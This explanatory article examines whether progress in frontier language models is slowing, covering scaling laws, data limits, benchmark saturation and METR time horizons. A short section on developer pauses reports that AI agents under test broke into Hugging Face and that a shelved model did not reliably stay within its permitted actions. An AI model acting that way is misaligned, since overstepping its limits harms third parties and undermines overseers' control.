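# Is progress in frontier language models slowing? Training data, synthetic data, long inputs, reasoning and hallucination

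## How language models are made, and what is said to be running out

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Companies make these models by training them on very large amounts of writing with very large amounts of computing hardware, and for years each new generation used more of both. Since late 2024 many people, including some founders of the field, have argued that this way of making progress is close to its end. They say that good human writing is running out, and that the most capable current models, called frontier models, still make mistakes that more writing and hardware may never fix. Others compare what the models can do from one year to the next and see no slowdown.

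### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a thousand-word article is about 1,300 tokens. The model has a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand tokens. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Given "The capital of France is", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "Paris". To produce a longer text, whether an essay, a computer program or a mathematical proof, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

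The model computes the probabilities from the input through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers in that chain that training can adjust are called parameters. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, in which the calculation at each token can draw on all the tokens before it. The parameters start out random, so an untrained model produces gibberish.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of setting a model's parameters. Developers gather text from web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, cut it into tokens and feed it through the model in batches. At every position, the software computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these penalties over all N tokens is the loss.

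loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(true token | the tokens before it)

A model that gives the true token a probability of 0.9 incurs a penalty of 0.11. The penalty is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. A model that guessed evenly among 100,000 tokens would incur a penalty of 11.5. The software then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. It changes all the parameters at once and goes on to the next batch.

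The correct answer to each prediction is the next token in the text, so nobody has to label the data. This is why developers could train on trillions of tokens, and why the supply of text matters so much. To lower its loss on a chemistry textbook, a model has to get some chemistry right, and it can only learn from the chemistry that somebody wrote down. The loss never reaches zero, however good the model, because no one could guess every word of a text from the words before it.

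Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. A common rule of thumb estimates it, for pretraining, as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out the corrections. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and then only those parameters count. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 model of July 2024 had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, for which the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer who wants to use more compute in pretraining therefore has to enlarge the model, train it on more text, or do both. "Scaling" means doing this on purpose, in the expectation that the loss will fall by an amount that formulas known as scaling laws estimate in advance.

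Outsiders have to guess, in part, how far the leading companies have scaled their models. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, describes training runs on tens of trillions of tokens that last more than a hundred days. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models, so much of the argument about data concerns amounts that are not public. The parameter counts that developers do report have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this may be due more to which developers still report than to how large the models are. Outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware, and those estimates have kept rising.

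### From a text predictor to a model that "thinks"

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training covers the later stages that make the model useful. In one part of post-training, the model trains on requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

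In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a task, something scores them, and the software changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from human preferences, usually through a second model trained to imitate human raters. It may also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum matches the known answer. This second kind of score is called a verifiable reward. Training on verifiable rewards uses up human text much more slowly than pretraining does, but it requires a supply of problems with reliable checks and a great deal of computation to generate attempts, many of which fail.

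Companies advertise some models as able to "think" before they answer. These models generate extra tokens, often thousands, to work through a problem before writing the reply. Each new token depends on the ones before, so the model can try an approach, run into a contradiction and start again. This working is useful largely because reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of working that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this type, o1, in preview in September 2024.

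None of this changes the parameters. The extra computation happens when the model is used, and researchers call it inference compute. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a reply with 10,000 tokens of working takes about a hundred times as much compute as a reply of 100 tokens. The question, any documents that come with it, the working and the answer must also all fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens that a model accepts at once.

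A language model can be improved with more training text, more parameters, better post-training, more time to work on each answer, or methods that get more out of the same material. People who say something is running out mostly mean the training text.

### Who says that progress is slowing

Talk of a limit became widespread in the autumn of 2024. In *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Heath (2024) reported on 22 November from the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, an industry conference, that everyone in AI seemed to agree new models were hitting a "scaling wall". He added that this might not matter, because attention was already moving to reasoning and to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

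Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the worry its best-known form a few weeks later, in a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, and he compared data to a fossil fuel. The field had reached "peak data", he said, and pretraining as people knew it would end. He did not predict an end to progress, and in the same talk he named agents, synthetic data (training text that models write themselves) and more inference compute as candidates for what would come next. The phrase spread, and by April 2026 Stanford HAI was attributing "peak data" to leading AI researchers without naming any.

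Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the most persistent critic of the whole approach, had been making a broader argument for longer. He published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, and in November 2024 he declared that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. His main argument, which is not really about data, is that systems that learn statistical patterns from text lack explicit rules and a stable model of the world, so they will keep inventing facts and failing at reasoning however much they are scaled up. He proposes combining neural networks with older, rule-based AI.

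Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award for work on neural networks, also objects to the method. Landymore writes in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that LeCun doubts language models will lead to truly advanced AI at all, and puts his hopes in "world models" that learn from physical data as well as language. Even if he is right, language models could still improve quickly for several years.

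Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, makes a more specific argument in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling". According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she argues that bigger models are not always better. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also plots two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models, and Dubach reports a systematic trend. These comparisons are evidence against relying on parameter count, but weaker evidence against scaling as a whole, because a model with few parameters can still be trained on a lot of data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. If a model of 8 billion parameters can beat an earlier one of 180 billion, that is also rapid progress, achieved without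 increasing model size.

Opinion about progress has shifted with individual product releases. Doubts returned in the summer of 2025, according to Landymore, after what he calls the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, and eased that November when Google released Gemini 3.

The latest and most official version of the claim comes from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that publishes an expert assessment every five years. A twelve-person panel chaired by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford wrote its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, which came out on 10 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the report's twelve takeaways. In the first, the panel writes that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints",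 and that this is "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds that new, high-quality data is scarce and that the computation behind frontier models has become too expensive. The panel thinks further gains will come from better algorithms and from smaller models that reason for longer. This is close to the position of Hooker, who sat on the panel.

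Constantin's headline is stronger than the takeaway. The panel describes a method under strain, but it does not claim in any of its twelve points that AI has stopped improving or is about to. In the last point, it calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to surprise people just as much if that pace holds. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces that Wooldridge's talk on the report will discuss why insiders in the field underestimated how far scaling would go. Having recently underestimated scaling, they have some reason to be careful about declaring it over.

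### Who says that it is not

Seven months earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), from the same Stanford institute, HAI, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Its first takeaway is that "AI capability is not plateauing" but accelerating. Several frontier models of 2025 met or exceeded human baselines on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. On OSWorld, which tests agents on tasks in real computer operating systems, the success rate rose from 12% to about 66%.

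The verdict comes with reservations. Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, who chair the Index, write that benchmarks are saturating, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to tell models apart, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. A review cited in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) found that the share of invalid questions ran from 2% on one widely used mathematics test to 42% on another. Progress is also uneven. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) lists multi-step planning and telling the time among the things at which AI still lags, with the best model reading an analogue clock correctly in about half of attempts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that its capabilities are impressive but far below what the benchmarks and the best-known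 forecasts imply. His criticism is about how capabilities are measured and does not concern a shortage of text.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, thinks a stall is possible but unlikely. He told The Guardian in January 2026 (*‘We could hit a wall’*) that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", and that a financial crash could follow, since many investors are counting on steady advances. But he also called a stall "a minority scenario". The wall he described is a difficulty that nobody foresees at present, so it cannot be the exhaustion of human text, which people have predicted for years. His slides from 2025 give some of his reasons for optimism. In them he describes the ability of AI systems to plan and act on their own as worse than that of humans but doubling every seven months, and extrapolates to human level within five years. This would not persuade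 someone who thinks an input is about to run out, because the extrapolation assumes that the inputs behind past progress will remain available.

### Why both Stanford reports can be right

The AI100 panel warns that good new text is scarce and computation is expensive, whereas the verdict in the AI Index is about the scores that models reach. A shortage of one input holds back those scores only if nothing else can take its place, and the panel names possible substitutes, such as better algorithms and longer reasoning. Models could therefore keep improving every year while developers get less and less from each additional token of web text. Progress could also stall despite plentiful text, if Marcus or LeCun is right about the method.

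The AI Index includes the "peak data" worry in its chapter on research and development, along with projections by the research institute Epoch AI that training text could run out between 2026 and 2032, but it still concludes that capability is accelerating. The two projects share a member, Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney who sat on the AI100 panel and is on the Index's steering committee.

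"AI is hitting a wall" is therefore several complaints under one name:

- Pretraining needs more good human text than exists, or than developers can obtain.
- Text that models write cannot replace it, and models that train on such text get worse.
- Models accept very long inputs but fail to use much of what is in them.
- Small errors add up over many steps, so that long tasks fail even when each step is easy.
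- Newer models hallucinate more than older ones, which is to say that they present more false or unsupported statements as fact.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. Developers could run out of web text while models get steadily better at indicating when they lack an answer. A developer with unlimited text could still build a model that loses track of the content halfway through a long contract, since training on many short documents teaches little about reading long ones. If synthetic text turned out to be a perfect substitute for human text, the shortage would end, but an agent might still make a fatal error during a task of two hundred steps.

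## What counts as slowing, and what the measurements show

The complaints in that list are reasons why progress might slow, which is a separate question from whether it has. People also mean different things by slowing. Some mean that the best models improved less this year than last year. Others mean that each improvement costs more than it used to, or that improvement is about to stop. Articles about AI often switch between these meanings, although evidence for one may not be evidence for the others.

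### Rate, return and ceiling

Let C be the capability of the best model on some agreed scale, and X the amount of some input, such as training compute or human text.

- The rate is falling if C rises by less each year than it did the year before.
- The return is falling if an additional unit of X raises C by less than earlier units did. The usual name for this is diminishing returns.
- A ceiling is a value of C that models of this kind cannot pass, however much X developers add. It is near if the remaining gap is small compared with the gains of recent years.

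The rate depends on the return and on how fast developers add the input:

gain per year = gain per unit of input × units of input added per year

Suppose that every doubling of compute adds ten points to C. Going from one unit of compute to two adds ten points. Going from eight units to sixteen also adds ten points but takes eight extra units, so the gain per extra unit falls from 10 to 1.25. Although returns diminish from the start, a developer that doubles its compute every year gains ten points a year for as long as it can keep doubling.

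Hardware growth has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about six in 2023. If nothing else had changed, annual progress should have slowed too.

A ceiling is harder to detect than a falling rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* why it does not fit an S-shaped curve to its data to estimate where progress will level off. The left half of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth, so small differences in the early data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. A curve that is still rising therefore cannot show whether there is a ceiling. Gains that shrink on many tests at once, while scores are still far from the maximum, would be better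 evidence of one.

A stall in one part of the process is still weaker evidence of slowing. In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining losses for its models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Over most of that period OpenAI's models became much more capable through post-training and longer reasoning. The published losses may also be misleading. Losses are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently, OpenAI admits that it measured them on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement.

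### Slowdowns that developers choose

Developers can also slow down on purpose, as two of the leading ones did in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

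OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*). Days later, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. By late November, OpenAI had released two later models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

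A shelved model is missing from any chart that plots models by release date. If the best public score had stood still that autumn, a reader could easily have blamed a shortage of data, when the cause was a safety decision. Outsiders don't know how much the pauses delayed progress, so they can't correct the charts for them. From 2026 on, a mild slowdown in public scores is therefore weaker evidence of technical limits than it would have been before.

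### One score from many tests

It is hard to compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026 on a single test, because questions that challenged GPT-4 are now too easy and GPT-4 would score close to zero on many current ones. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number per model.

The method relies on overlap. If one model took tests A and B, and a later model took tests B and C, their results on B connect the two. As Epoch AI describes it, each benchmark gets an S-shaped logistic curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. In its standard form the curve is:

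expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores Epoch has collected. A model gets a high C by doing well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a high D when capable models do badly on it. Chess ratings work in a similar way. They can compare players who have never met, just as this method can compare models that haven't taken the same benchmarks.

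Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its page on GPT-6 Astra (2026) give the scores of several record-setting models, and Bogaart and colleagues add the latest.

| Model | Date | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | under 2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 22 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
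| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | too short a gap to say |

The record rose by about 17 points between April 2024 and April 2025, and the talk of a wall in November 2024 came in the middle of that rise. Progress had looked much slower in the year before. GPT-4 had been, in the words of *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), "undeniably the best in the world" for that year, and the new record in April 2024 beat the old one by less than two points. Projecting that pace forward would have given a record of about 129 in April 2025.

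The flat year proved little because the record moves only when a developer releases a better model, and developers release major models at irregular intervals. The same caution applies to periods of fast progress. Bogaart and colleagues place Claude Fable 5.2 above the trend for reasoning models but call its score "just one data point". The jump is also smaller than the table shows, because Epoch has revised GPT-6 Astra's score to 169.

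The index does not show a falling rate over longer periods. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the record score rose about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, about 90% faster than before. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was close to that pace.

The meaning of a point is less clear. The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every a would also leave them unchanged. Epoch therefore had to choose both the zero and the size of a point. The relative spacing of the scores also depends on the assumption of a logistic curve. With another curve, the step from 125 to 135 might be larger or smaller than the step from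 165 to 175.

Naam reports that, among the models METR has tested, a gain of about five ECI points has come with a doubling of the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. At 15 points a year, task length would double three times, an eightfold increase. Progress that looks steady in ECI points can therefore look explosive in hours. A modest slowdown on one scale could be invisible on another, but a complete stop would show on all of them.

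Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026 and can now estimate how likely one model is to be better than another. It puts the probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72%. The change moved scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. But Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on what number Epoch enters for a perfect score, a weakness that will matter more as models improve. Epoch has to enter a number slightly below 100% because a logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability.

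### Evidence from inside one developer

The public record may understate how fast the newest models are improving. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, improvement was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement, which draws on more than the index, puts the figure between 1.3 and 3.

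Including unreleased models affects this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone fit a different explanation, in which capability jumped once with Claude Mythos and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that explanation is untenable once the internal models are included.

Researchers disagree about what caused the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain it, and very tentatively attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, progress per year rose without any increase in progress per dollar.

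Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle in data, compute or algorithms for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

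### Progress in hours of human work

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR collected tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them while being timed. It uses estimated times for the rest. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

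METR fits a curve to the results of each model separately. In slightly rearranged form it is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate drops as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. With a horizon of two hours and β equal to 1, a model would succeed at 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

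A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR found that GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and someone who knows the code well would often need much less time.

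In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised estimates, *Time Horizon 1.1*, based on 228 tasks, up from 170. Of these, 31 were tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

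METR did not run the oldest models on the new tasks, so the first row combines old estimates with new ones. In both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting point moves later, which means progress sped up. But the trend also depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the estimate for the original GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, so the trend became steeper although the models were the same.

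GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, but the growth in models' time horizons did not suggest a slowdown. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by then. They had not, but he still judged progress to be somewhat faster than before. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours.

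### How far to trust the horizons

The twelve-hour figure is shaky. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, described in its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). The software had been penalising large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the strongest models' horizons were too long. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and affected early models less. On a trend that doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut equals about a month of progress.

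Other choices matter more. Without the small share of tasks that METR has made public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just very good at a handful of optimisation tasks. In the same note, METR reports that the model's horizon fell from twelve hours to nine when its results on all tasks shorter than 15 minutes were replaced with perfect scores. Occasional failures on easy tasks had kept the curve of success against task length shallow, and without them it dropped more steeply.

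Samples are also small in the middle of the range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR's data contained only 14 tasks. A co-author of the original work wrote in a January note published by METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

These errors matter a lot when comparing two models released a few months apart, but less over several years. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about two-hundredfold, so even if the later figure is twice the true value, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks about a hundred times as long as GPT-4 could.

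Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Extending the length of tasks AI can do from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

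This weakens part of the case for acceleration. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. Most of the range where doublings are easier to achieve lies between those two horizons, so some of the sudden speed-up after 2024 may come from how the horizon is measured. Horizons have kept doubling since then, although those doublings have been harder to achieve.

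By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and it has none longer than 30 hours. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to METR's own analysis, 80% of its estimates for other tasks fall within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. For a model that completes most of the tasks, the measured horizon depends on a few of these long tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

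METR released a successor in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models on skills relevant to AI research. According to an MIT Technology Review account relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes far longer tasks and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

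### Why every test goes flat

A saturated test shows almost no progress, whatever the true pace. Suppose that scores follow a logistic curve, and that a model starts at 50% and its successors improve in equal steps of capability. If each step is one logit (the curve's natural unit), the scores are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15, 7 and 3, so a chart of the scores would suggest a slowdown even though each model is as big an advance as the last.

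Scores near zero hide progress in the same way. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for test designers. A thousand questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences, but only among models near that level. Questions of widely varying difficulty cover a wider range of models, but the results are noisier because there are few questions at each level.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems between the two results after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath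 as a whole.

ARC Prize has had to keep replacing its ARC-AGI tests. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, came out in March 2025. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts a model into small games without telling it the rules. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored about 0.5% at launch, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% that July.

The next record, set in September, depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models. Anyone who compared the 99.9% with July's 30% would be counting better software around the model as progress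 in the model. Better software is still progress for many users, but it is not evidence about training.

Faulty questions can also make scores level off below 100%. SWE-bench Verified, for years the most prominent test of programming, asks models to repair real software and checks the repairs with automatic tests. OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59% of those examined, about 82 problems, had checks that reject correct solutions. A model that repaired everything correctly could therefore still lose around 16 percentage points. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A plateau on such a test might have three or four causes, only one of which is a plateau in ability. Stewart (2026) reports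 in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has since started an initiative to audit benchmarks.

### Where progress does look slow

The better tests mostly consist of short, well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. Sceptics have a stronger case when they look at how useful the models are to people.

Marcus has long complained about reliability, and his complaint applies to the 50% horizon, because models fail half of all attempts at tasks of that length. This may be fine for a programmer who can test the result in a minute, but a company that has to check every line of a contract by hand gains much less. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra amounted to artificial general intelligence. The model's ECI score gives him some support, since it was close to the existing trend rather than well above it, but that trend was rising, so the score is not a sign of a slowdown.

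OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents succeed at its researchers' real tasks. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. These rates are far below what the benchmark horizons suggest, which is Naam's main objection to the benchmarks, but they rose steeply over those seven months. Success also varied by type of task. In October it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

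Profits have changed less. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were extending their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. This is disappointing for investors, but profit responds slowly to new technology, and a yes-or-no question doesn't capture growing effects at companies that already answer yes. Meanwhile, Stewart reports that near-daily use of the models has more than doubled.

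*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Before a release, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for it, and writing code faster does not speed up those steps. A much better model could therefore produce only a small gain in finished products, at least until firms reorganise the rest of the work.

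Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have moved their expected date for "weakly general AI" later. As of July 2026, they expected it in August 2028. Part of the reason may be the question's criteria, which require a single system to pass a demanding version of the Turing test and master the video game Montezuma's Revenge, among other things. Developers have little commercial reason to build a system that does all of them.

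METR's November tests contain perhaps the best evidence for the sceptics. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended tasks. The tests show that rapid progress on checkable tasks has not carried over to all the judgement that research requires, but one round cannot show whether models are getting better at such work or how fast.

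## Diminishing returns from larger training runs

Researchers had measured diminishing returns from larger training runs by 2020, in the same work that persuaded companies to build larger models. People often describe these diminishing returns as something developers discovered later, when their models had become very large.

### Two scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how the loss depended on the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the compute used. Each relationship was a power law, so every doubling of one of these quantities reduced the loss by the same percentage. For parameters, the reduction was about 5%, as long as there was enough text. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer could estimate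 a large model's loss before paying to train it.

The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies built very large models along these lines. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found that, contrary to earlier advice, model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher.

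Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the error to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their runs and measured some losses partway through. A model stopped partway does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) later reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result by copying other details of their set-up, including a long warm-up period and a parameter count that left out the model's last layer.

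### The formula, with numbers

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how fast those two terms shrink as N and D grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

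Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so if both grow by the same factor, ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times as many of each.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
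| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

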